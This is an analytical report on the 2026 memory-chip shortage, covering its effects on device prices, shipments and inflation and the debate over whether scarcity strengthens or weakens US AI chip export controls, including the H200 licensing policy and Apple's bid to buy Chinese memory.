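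Hetzscholdt also quotes Nabila Popal of IDC, who said in February 2026 that phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical" even after memory prices settled.

### PCs

PC shipments fell by 20.1 per cent to 62.7 million in the third quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). This overstates the drop in demand, because PC makers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises and spent the third quarter selling that stock. Second-quarter shipments were down by only 3.8 per cent. Over the two quarters, IDC's figures imply a fall of about 12 per cent, which is probably a better guide to demand.

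The end of Windows 10 also makes the comparison look worse. Microsoft stopped supporting the system for most users in October 2025, so many people and companies bought new PCs around then. *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026) reports that HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, told analysts in November 2026 that this wave of replacement was "mostly behind us". Some decline was coming anyway. But IDC already knew about the Windows deadline in November 2025, when it forecast that PC shipments would fall by 2.4 per cent in 2026. A month later, its pessimistic scenario for the memory shortage was a fall of 8.9 per cent. The Windows cycle can account for only a small part of the decline that followed, and it cannot explain why phone shipments fell by a similar amount.

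According to HP's accounts, memory and storage made up 15 to 18 per cent of what the company paid for a PC's parts at the start of its financial year, in November 2025. By the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026, they made up close to 40 per cent.

HP's parts bill per machine rose by around 40 per cent, assuming the cost of parts other than memory and storage has not changed, even though the company was redesigning PCs to save money. If the parts originally cost $100, including $15 for memory and storage, then memory and storage must now cost about $57 (85 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6) to make up 40 per cent of the new total, which comes to $142. Starting from $18 gives a total of $137. Parkhill expects memory and storage costs to keep rising in the coming year, though more slowly, and processor costs to rise too.

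HP sold far fewer PCs for more money. Ehsan (2026), in *HP Earnings*, reports that its PC division shipped 29 per cent fewer units in the quarter, while revenue rose by 14 per cent to $11.8 billion. Dividing one change by the other gives the change in revenue per machine:

- All PCs: 1.14 ÷ 0.71 = 1.61, a rise of 61 per cent.
- Consumer PCs: 0.93 ÷ 0.69 = 1.35, a rise of 35 per cent.
- Business PCs: 1.23 ÷ 0.72 = 1.71, a rise of 71 per cent.

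These figures reflect changes in what was sold as well as in price. Business customers moved to premium models, partly to run AI on their own computers, and a division's revenue can include more than computer sales. The consumer figure is closer to a pure price increase, and is about what HP would need to cover its higher parts costs.

HP did not pass on the whole cost. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reports net earnings of $769 million, 3.3 per cent less than a year earlier. Adjusted earnings were 83 cents a share, including 15 cents from import tariff refunds. Without the refunds, they would have been 68 cents, compared with 93 cents a year earlier.

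The company responds to the shortage first with cheaper designs, such as the $699 Omnibook 5 laptop, and raises prices only after trying those. At the average price for the third quarter, 16 gigabytes of DRAM cost about $243, up from roughly $58 a year earlier. Fitting a laptop with 8 gigabytes instead of 16 therefore saves its maker about $120, but the laptop slows down sooner when running several programs at once.

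Shoppers may see some discounts this winter because retailers worry that they hold too many expensive PCs. But IDC does not expect prices to fall anywhere near where they were a year ago.

### Graphics cards, consoles and memory for home builders

People who build or upgrade their own PCs buy memory at retail prices, and they have lost one of their main suppliers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and solid-state drives to consumers under its nearly 30-year-old Crucial brand. It kept shipping to shops until February 2026. Micron said that AI data centres had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to improve supply for its larger, strategic customers. It still makes the same kinds of chips, but consumers can now get them only in other companies' products.

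Retail prices have risen even more than contract prices. Hetzscholdt cites a German index in which DDR5 memory costs about six times as much as in July 2025. In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, a 128-gigabyte kit reached 514,800 yen. South African prices for memory and solid-state drives roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. IDC analysts predicted in December 2025 that small local PC assemblers and people building their own machines would carry the greatest burden.

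Higher memory prices also make graphics cards more expensive to produce. The 16-gigabyte version of Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti went on sale in April 2025 at a list price of $429. At the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, its memory alone would cost about $243. Nvidia or its partners would have to raise the price, accept a much smaller profit or make fewer cards.

Nvidia appears to have made fewer consumer graphics cards. Hetzscholdt reports that the company has rationed them and that shops charge well above the list price. Nvidia has little financial reason to make more, because data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter. Everything else, including games, made up 7 per cent.

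Consoles have also become more expensive. *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS in July 2026, listed them with laptops and phones among the products Americans were already paying more for. Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, went on sale at $1,049. However, the memory shortage did not start the rise in console prices. Sony added $50 to the American price of the PlayStation 5 in August 2025, and Microsoft raised Xbox prices in May and October of that year. Those increases came before most of the rise in memory prices, when new American tariffs were adding to the cost of imported electronics.

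### Servers, storage and other business equipment

Ordinary business servers contain far more memory than PCs, so the same price rise adds thousands of dollars to each one. At average prices, the memory for a server with 512 gigabytes of DRAM would have cost about $1,850 in the third quarter of 2025 and about $7,800 a year later. Server processors are scarce as well.

Hard drives contain little DRAM, but AI data centres need them to store large amounts of data cheaply. According to Hetzscholdt, Seagate has already allocated most of its output through the end of 2028 for "nearline" drives, the high-capacity kind that data centres use. Western Digital has written scheduled price increases into its supply agreements. A company that wants many of these drives but has no supply agreement may therefore have to wait years or buy from a dealer.

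Solid-state drives have become very profitable to make. SanDisk, which makes both the drives and the NAND flash inside them, recently reported a gross margin of 85 per cent, meaning that production costs took up 15 cents of each dollar of sales.

Producer prices, which measure what American manufacturers charge, have risen much less than memory prices. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (2026) charts an index for makers of storage devices that stays between about 58 and 62 for most of the period, then climbs by roughly a fifth to 72–74 by 2026. O'Trakoun (2026) reports in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that prices of semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26.0 per cent in the year to April, the largest annual rise since the series began in 1984. Prices of computers and related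 equipment rose 7.8 per cent in the year to February, also a record.

These indexes probably understate what American businesses pay for memory. A US producer price index covers only goods made in the United States, which has less than 5 per cent of the world's DRAM and flash capacity. Most of the price increase happens in South Korea and other places where the chips are made.

Cars and telecoms equipment often use older kinds of memory, such as DDR4, because their makers keep a tested design in production for many years. At October's record price, one gigabyte of DDR4 costs $27.50, which is a serious expense in a $100 home router. In a $40,000 car with 16 gigabytes, the memory would cost $440, or about 1 per cent of the car's price.

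Consistent with this estimate, new vehicle prices rose by only 0.7 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The greater risk for carmakers is failing to get a chip at all, because a missing part worth a few dollars can delay a whole car.

### Why large buyers are better protected

Large companies protect themselves with long-term agreements. They promise to buy a set volume for several years, and sometimes pay in advance or accept a minimum price. In return, the supplier reserves capacity for them and often limits how far the price can rise. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Hetzscholdt. Micron has 26, up from 16.

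These agreements make the shortage worse for buyers without them. Suppose customers order 100 units of memory, half of them under contract, but the factory can make only 90. If it fills the contracts in full, the other buyers get 40 of the 50 units they ordered, so they face a 20 per cent shortage when the overall shortage is 10 per cent.

Small buyers also pay more. Spot prices for DDR4 were about 63 to 70 per cent above contract prices in autumn 2026. Small buyers cannot easily get contract prices, because they may not know how much memory they will need in three years and can seldom afford to pay in advance. Suppliers also have little reason to negotiate separately with thousands of small customers when a few cloud companies will take most of their output.

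A university laboratory with a $100,000 grant might plan to buy ten servers at $10,000 each, with 512 gigabytes of memory per server. If the memory then costs an extra $5,900 per server, the grant pays for only six. Small businesses that need a few servers can also afford fewer, though they can sometimes rent computing power or use old machines for longer.

Small shops have to tie up more money in each phone they stock and wait longer to sell it. Omdia expects some independent retailers to leave the market, while telecoms operators and large chains can better afford to hold expensive stock.

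Size does not always protect a device maker from high memory prices, even if it makes its own memory. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, while the division that makes its phones and televisions lost 0.8 trillion won. Samsung sold almost as many phones as a year earlier, but memory prices reduced its profit on them.

Apple's experience suggests that supply contracts mainly delay higher memory costs. In December 2025, IDC considered Apple and Samsung "structurally hedged" because their cash and supply agreements let them secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Yet Apple raised prices in June 2026. A 12-month agreement from mid-2025 would have expired around then, although Apple does not publish its terms. Shops then stocked up on iPhones in the third quarter because they expected further increases.

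Apple has other advantages that don't depend on contracts. Its customers can generally afford to pay more, and memory is a smaller part of an expensive phone's price. It also postponed the basic iPhone 18 to 2027, leaving only premium models for the September 2026 launch. Its shipments stayed flat in a quarter when the market shrank by a fifth.

### Effects on poorer countries

Phone shipments to Africa fell by 39 per cent in the third quarter, the largest drop of any region in Omdia's figures. Shipments also fell by more than 20 per cent in Latin America, in the Middle East and in Asia outside Greater China. North America held up better.

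Price is part of the reason. People in poorer countries buy more of the cheap phones for which memory costs matter most, and weak currencies and general inflation have reduced what they can afford. Americans can often pay in instalments through their phone operator or trade in an old device. In India, retail phone prices have risen 21 per cent in 2026, the largest increase in any market Counterpoint tracks.

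Omdia found that manufacturers sent fewer phones to Africa even where people still wanted them, because they preferred to use scarce parts in more profitable products. The fall in shipments therefore reflects manufacturers' decisions as well as buyers who found phones too expensive. Some buyers have turned to refurbished phones, and in some lower-income markets they have had to settle for basic feature phones. People whose only computer is a phone can lose most of their internet access as a result.

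### US inflation and other causes

Computer prices in American shops began to rise quickly in July 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that prices for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants rose by 3.5 per cent that month, which was almost all of their 3.9 per cent rise over the year to July. They then rose by 3.8 per cent in August, 1.4 per cent in September and 0.5 per cent in October, for a total of about 9.5 per cent over the four months from July. There is no annual figure for October because a government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting prices in October 2025.

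Computer prices have risen year on year only twice in the past 15 years, the first time at the height of the pandemic, according to Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices*. The increase from August to October is equivalent to 25 per cent a year, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). But the monthly rises were already shrinking, so the headline makes the trend look stronger than it was by October.

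The official rise is much smaller than the 35 per cent increase in HP's revenue per consumer PC. The category also includes printers and smart speakers, and shops were still selling PCs bought before the latest price increases. The bureau also tries to compare equivalent products, so it does not count a customer's choice of a more expensive model as inflation.

Smartphone prices fell by 10.9 per cent in the year to July, which seems to contradict the evidence of rising prices elsewhere. This is probably in large part because the bureau adjusts for quality. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but has a better camera and processor, the bureau records a fall in price. Americans also buy many premium phones, which the shortage affects less. Prices were roughly flat from July to October, so the long decline may have stopped. They rose by 1.4 per cent in October, the largest monthly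 increase on record, but that is weak evidence about the effect of memory because Apple launched its first folding phone in time for that month's figures.

The shortage's effect on computer prices has added little to overall inflation. Computers make up about 0.3 per cent of the consumer price index, so a 9.5 per cent rise in their prices adds less than 0.03 percentage points. Software has a larger measured effect. O'Trakoun reports that prices for software and accessories rose by 14.5 per cent in the year to May, adding more than 0.15 points to the inflation measure that the Federal Reserve watches most closely. Some of that effect may be measurement error, because the measure does not adjust software for quality. If a company adds AI features and charges more, the whole increase counts as inflation.

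American tariffs are a poor explanation for the worldwide fall in shipments. They apply to goods entering the United States, yet phone shipments held up relatively well in North America and fell most in Africa. Tariffs have raised some American prices, and Austan Goolsbee of the Federal Reserve named them, along with oil, among the current pressures on inflation. The weak world economy is a more plausible contributor to the fall in shipments, and IDC names it, along with disrupted shipping, as a reason for the drop in PC shipments. But a weak economy alone would not have more than doubled memory's share of HP's parts bill.

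## The case that scarcity strengthens hardware controls

Some American lawmakers and campaigners treat the shortage as a reason to tighten export controls. If every factory is full, a company that the United States refuses to supply cannot easily order elsewhere, and the chips it wanted can go to American customers. Only a few companies make the essential parts, so governments need to regulate only those few. More of the world's new computing hardware is also going into large data centres, which officials could inspect. Chipmakers with more orders than they can fill might lose little from an export ban.

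### Exports as a loss to American buyers

In September 2025, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that because advanced chips were in short supply, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*).

Carson's point is about what American buyers lose. For legal purchases, it is reasonable to infer from the state of the industry that the foreign buyer cannot soon replace the chip. Nobody can open a new fab quickly, and Nvidia's American competitors depend on the same suppliers of packaging and memory. The buyer might still turn to smugglers, rented computing power or Chinese chips.

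Carson was supporting the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which would have given American customers priority. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it, and Democrat Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored it. Its stated purpose, quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, was to ensure that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants".

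To get an export licence, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered Americans a right of first refusal, the chance to buy the chips before the foreign customer. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests and did not expect the export to create one, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An early version of the bill covered sales to allies as well as rivals. The version the Senate passed concerned sales to "countries of concern", as MacKenzie explained in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a statement for Carson's group.

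Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate approved the measure by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. The House version had no equivalent. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators to remove the measure, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Congress left it out of the final bill.

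The GAIN AI Act is still not law, and Congress has moved on to other measures. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the House's final version of the new defence bill included three export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
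- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Under the GAIN AI Act, a chipmaker could have met the conditions for exporting to China once it had filled American orders, so the control would have loosened as the shortage eased. The AI Overwatch Act takes a different approach, with a ban that does not depend on supply.

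Critics of the GAIN AI Act mostly attacked its design. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that American chips would become less valuable abroad because foreign customers would know while negotiating that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. During a shortage, many foreign customers would probably accept that risk because they have few alternatives, but they would have less reason to accept it once supply recovered.

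CSIS objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that pose no threat to national security. The two sides disagree about what the control is for. There is little reason to restrict weak chips if the aim is to deny China powerful ones, but weak chips matter too if the aim is to protect American supply, because they use memory and packaging that could have gone into better chips.

### The January 2026 policy on H200 sales

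The US government accepted part of the zero-sum argument when it eased its limits on chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. In a bureau press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

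Three of those conditions concern supply. The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that:

- The sale will not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" that American customers place for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times".
- The exporter will not divert "global foundry capacity" that would otherwise make chips of a "similar node or more advanced" for American users.
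- The total processing performance (TPP) exported to China and Macau will be at most 50 per cent of the TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States.

Other conditions deal with security. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out military users, including those who connect remotely.

The 50 per cent limit caps China's total for each product at half of America's, but it does not reserve any of this year's output for American buyers, because it counts all American shipments since the product went on sale. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers before this year, it could send 1 million to China even if it sold none to Americans this year.

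The ban on delays is broader, but the rule does not define "normal lead times". If a shortage makes customers wait a year for every order, an exporter could argue that a year is normal. The bureau has promised to check certifications routinely, but the exporter knows much more about its own order book than the bureau does.

In practice, China has limited the trade more than these conditions have. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each may buy up to 100,000 chips, for a total of up to 1 million. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in storage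 in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

Those November figures come from *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It also quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, who told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had not included any in its sales forecast. Kress did not explain the decision. The licensing policy remains in place, as Faisal noted in early December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

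### What an H200 takes from other chips

Whether an H200 for China leaves American buyers with fewer chips depends on what else Nvidia could have made with the same inputs. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. The two generations use closely related TSMC processes (4N and 4NP), according to Epoch AI, so they compete for some of the same production lines.

But Epoch AI concludes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, rather than logic wafers, limited AI chip production in 2025. AI chips used only a small share of logic wafers, so Nvidia could outbid phone makers for more. An order for new H200s would therefore mainly have tightened the supply of HBM and packaging.

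The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288, so two H200s use about as much as one B300. The memory in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong could therefore have supplied about 294,000 B300s (600,000 × 141 ÷ 288). This is an upper estimate of the loss because it assumes that manufacturers could have supplied the same amount of memory in the stacks a B300 needs, and that Nvidia had enough of everything else needed to make the chips.

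The constraint may have shifted since then, as TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer process than the H200, so the two do not compete directly for logic wafers. They still compete for memory makers' capacity and may compete for packaging.

Memory makers can also respond to extra orders by moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. A gigabyte of HBM usually takes three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so the memory in one H200 displaces about 420 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 26 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. To the extent that memory makers do this, the export hurts laptop and phone buyers more and American AI companies less.

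The January policy does not match these constraints well. Its condition on foundry capacity refers to chips of a "similar node", meaning the process used to make the logic chip, and does not mention packaging or HBM. An exporter could truthfully certify that it had diverted no logic wafers while using memory that an American customer's Blackwell chips needed. The condition on delays would cover that case, but officials would have to trace a late delivery to a particular memory shortage.

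Nvidia answers the zero-sum argument by saying that it already puts American customers first, which would make the GAIN AI Act unnecessary, as Particle.news' *Nvidia Opposes GAIN AI Act as Congress Seeks to Prioritize U.S. Access* reported. If so, Nvidia exports only what is left after filling American orders, and exports do not reduce American supply.

Nvidia's answer is most convincing for chips it has already made. Selling an H200 from stock uses no new memory or packaging, and it takes nothing from American companies if they prefer newer chips. The answer is incomplete for new production. An American company waiting for Blackwell chips might not want an H200 but could still wait longer because Nvidia put scarce memory into H200s for China. A right of first refusal on the H200 would not help that company.

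When memory limits chip production, each newly made H200 that is exported reduces American supply by up to about half a B300. The loss is smaller if memory makers can expand HBM output, and close to zero for old stock that Americans do not want. Carson's claim that each exported chip means one fewer for the United States is therefore too simple.

### Few suppliers and large sites

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced logic chips. Three companies make nearly all the HBM. A government that can influence those companies does not need to watch every firm that designs or buys chips.

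Aarne and Petrie (2025) build on this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes international agreements on AI. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and inspectors inside the factories would check that chips left with the agreed security features.

Part of the scheme is to examine a random sample of finished devices in great detail, perhaps one in every thousand. If someone has tampered with n devices and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance that they pick at least one of them is:

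1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. The chance is 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000 but only about 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Factory inspection is therefore much better at catching cheating on the scale needed to train a large model than at catching a few bad chips.

Some US rules already apply to chip manufacturers and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

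None of this depends on a shortage, since the same few companies dominated the industry before it began. But scarcity may make them more willing to cooperate with controls. A full factory can turn away a questionable order and sell the capacity to someone else, while a factory with idle machines would lose the revenue. This is an inference from incentives, and it would be weaker if the questionable customer offered to pay much more.

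The argument about large sites depends on advanced AI needing a lot of computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think an agreement could still work, because small clusters cannot train the most powerful models, which are likely to pose the greatest international risks.

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. A company could reach that total with 2,500 chips at the main export threshold of 4,800 TPP, or with about 570 chips just under the January policy's limit of 21,000.

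A cluster rated at 12 million TPP can perform up to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, it would take about 154 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A cutoff of 12 million TPP therefore exempts small users while covering clusters that could train a large model in a few months.

The idea that the shortage makes this kind of oversight easier is an inference, and Aarne and Petrie do not argue it. Data centres are taking a larger share of the world's memory, and manufacturers are shipping fewer phones and PCs, so a larger share of new hardware probably ends up in large facilities. But officials were never very worried about phones and laptops, which are poorly suited to training advanced models. Moving memory from a million laptops to a data centre therefore raises the share of computing power that inspectors could reach, but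 does little to reduce the risk from hardware outside data centres.

A shortage of graphics cards is more relevant, because people can combine the cards into small AI clusters. But inspectors would gain more if owners of AI accelerators kept them at fewer sites. A shortage does not guarantee that, since companies that cannot get enough chips or electricity in one place may spread their machines across several.

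### What chipmakers lose from a ban

A seller with more orders than it can fill should lose little money when a government restricts one of its markets. Suppose a company can make 100 chips and has orders for 130, including 10 from China. If the government bans the Chinese sales, the company still has 120 orders and sells all 100 chips. It loses only the extra amount, if any, that Chinese customers would have paid. This too is an inference, since no prominent official, lawmaker or researcher appears to have argued publicly that the shortage makes controls easier to sustain for this reason.

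Nvidia's accounts support the arithmetic. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. It then stopped the shipments and left them out of its forecast.

Nvidia's political behaviour fits less well. In late 2025, when HBM was already scarce, Nvidia led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, with White House support. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, was still arguing in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia seems to have been thinking about its long-term position in China, which a full order book today does not protect.

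The wider industry also continues to resist. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July 2026 news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described significant opposition from technology companies to all three bills now before Congress. The bills advanced anyway, but The Business Times attributes their recent momentum to anger over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export rules. Lawmakers had questioned Huang about the diversion of chips to China and about a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

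## The case that scarcity weakens hardware controls

A shortage also gives people reasons to resist or evade controls. Companies that cannot get enough memory ask why the government discourages them from buying it in China. Chinese suppliers attract customers who had little reason to consider them before, and higher prices help these suppliers pay for new factories. Smugglers may earn more from each restricted chip. If these pressures are strong enough, they could weaken controls when chips are hardest to get.

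The best test so far concerns ordinary memory. Since the spring of 2026, Apple has sought the US government's approval to buy chips from CXMT and YMTC, the two Chinese memory makers on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

### Complaints from manufacturers

Nine industry associations, representing companies that make or depend on consumer electronics, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about an "urgent imbalance in the market for memory chips". They warned of higher prices for American households and disruption to the manufacture of cars and medical devices. According to CSIS, they asked the government to:

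- expand memory production in the United States and allied countries
- negotiate trade deals that make supply chains more resilient
- ensure that consumer-facing companies get a share of existing output
- look again at how money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, could relieve the shortage
- address regulatory barriers that limit global supply.

Only the last request could mean looser controls. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Lutnick about the car industry and wanted the administration to press Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to supply American buyers first. That is closer to the reasoning behind the GAIN AI Act than to an argument for buying from China.

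Voters do not seem to have added much pressure. Computers have contributed very little to overall inflation, and the retailer Best Buy reported that customers were still buying laptops despite the higher prices. Most of the documented lobbying comes from companies.

### Apple's request

Apple raised the prices of its Macs, iPads and some other products in June 2026 and blamed the memory shortage. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Apple had been lobbying officials about CXMT for more than a month and wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. The newspaper cited six people familiar with the talks, as summarized in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026).

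Apple proposed using the Chinese chips only in devices for the Chinese market, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026). It could then use more of the memory from its other suppliers in American devices. Apple also tried to buy from YMTC in 2022 but gave up after a backlash in Congress.

Apple has confirmed little of this. In August its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not tell the *Wall Street Journal* whether the company was testing Chinese memory, but said the shortage was so large that "we have to look at all options" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*).

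HP and Acer reportedly already use CXMT memory in some computers they sell outside the United States. If so, they started without any change in American rules.

Apple also did not need permission, because neither the 1260H list nor the Entity List bars private purchases. It would need a licence to share product information with either firm, for example to have a custom part made. But Khan said "there isn't a lot of customization" for memory, and Stanciuc concludes that the Commerce Department cannot stop Apple from buying standard chips.

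That may understate the government's influence. Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026) explains that anyone sending controlled technical information to an advanced chip factory in China needs a licence, which the department would usually refuse. The rule covers CXMT's factories without naming the company. Apple would therefore have to test and approve CXMT's chips without sharing much about its own designs. Apple's request for an assurance also suggests that it feared the rules would change, or that buying the chips without an assurance would cause a political backlash.

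### The case against buying Chinese memory

Micron urged the administration to reject Apple's plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Hess (2026) writes in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* that President Trump must choose between cheaper products and domestic chip production, both of which he has promoted.

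Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States. It plans to spend $250 billion on projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia, and eventually make 40 per cent of its DRAM in the country. These plants will take years to open. If Chinese companies win large customers during the shortage and keep them afterwards, Micron could face weaker demand and lower prices when the plants open.

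Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also argue that government intervention could "distort" the memory market and make the shortage worse. This is a reasonable objection to price caps or compulsory allocation, but a poor argument for stopping Apple from buying from CXMT, because blocking a legal purchase would itself be an intervention. The three companies also profit from high prices and have an interest in excluding a competitor, though their concern about future investment may still be valid.

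In late July, a bipartisan group of senators led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Chuck Schumer asked Apple to commit by 21 August to avoiding memory from both Chinese firms. Several of the senators represent states where Micron or SK Hynix is building. Their letter made three main arguments:

- Apple would come to depend on a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company.
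- The limit to devices sold in China would not last, because once Apple had approved a part, using it worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away".
- Other buyers would follow Apple's example, just as American memory production was expanding.

The senators also disputed that Chinese memory would make devices cheaper, citing an analysis that found CXMT's prices were sometimes higher than its competitors'. This weakens the case for lower prices but not the case for more supply, because a company that cannot get enough memory may be willing to pay the going rate for more.

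Lutnick sided with the opponents. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he told the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 August, and said he had told Apple so "plainly".

The dispute does not seem to have helped Apple negotiate with its existing suppliers. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) called Apple's attempt to use CXMT as a bargaining chip a setback. MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) cited a late October *Wall Street Journal* report that flash storage suppliers Apple had once "bullied" were still "getting their revenge".

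### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

The security case depends partly on the two companies' links to the Chinese state. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (June 2026) listed CXMT on the grounds that it was directly affiliated with China's industry ministry and indirectly affiliated with the body that supervises state-owned companies. The notice also found that this body indirectly owned YMTC, which had indirect links to the industry ministry and to the agency for defence science and technology.

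The notice identifies many other companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, as contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining civilian and military industry, but it does not make that finding for CXMT or YMTC. In a separate court case that YMTC had brought, the Pentagon argued that it had "substantial" evidence and that YMTC's products had military applications, according to *DOD Says Chipmaker Belongs On Chinese Military List* (Lyskawa, 2026). Military applications alone are weak evidence that a chipmaker works with the armed forces, because military equipment can use many ordinary memory chips.

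In February 2026, the Pentagon published a notice that would have removed both companies from the list, then withdrew it. CXMT said the withdrawal came on the same day (Pan and Dey, 2026, Reuters). The removal may never have taken legal effect, since the June notice treats the January 2025 list as the most recent one, though people often describe the episode as a removal followed by a reinstatement. The Pentagon has not publicly explained the February notice, so there is no good evidence that the memory shortage prompted it.

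CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August. The company says it makes chips for civilian and commercial use and has no affiliation with the Chinese military. It argues that the designation was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process.

Two other rulings that summer make the lawsuit more promising than it might look:

- On 7 August, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the Chinese drug services company WuXi AppTec. The judge found factual problems with all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).
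- An appeals court found that the Pentagon had violated the due process rights of a maker of lidar, a kind of laser sensor, when it listed the company again. It should first have disclosed its unclassified reasons and let the company respond, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains.

The second ruling may help CXMT less than the first. CXMT says it spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information, so the government could argue that the company had a chance to respond. No court appears to have ruled in CXMT's case yet. A victory would remove a source of stigma and some restrictions on government contracts, but it would not lift the separate export rule on goods for making advanced chips.

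### The Trump–Xi meeting in September

In late August, a rumour spread that Trump would let Apple buy the Chinese chips after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and Micron's shares fell. Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, noted that the rumour relied heavily on a single social media post. AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) attributed it to a "questionable leaker". Two days later, Han (2026), in *Apple is only the test*, also cited unnamed sources who said that Washington could allow the purchases. Han may have had separate sources, but none of these reports confirms a decision.

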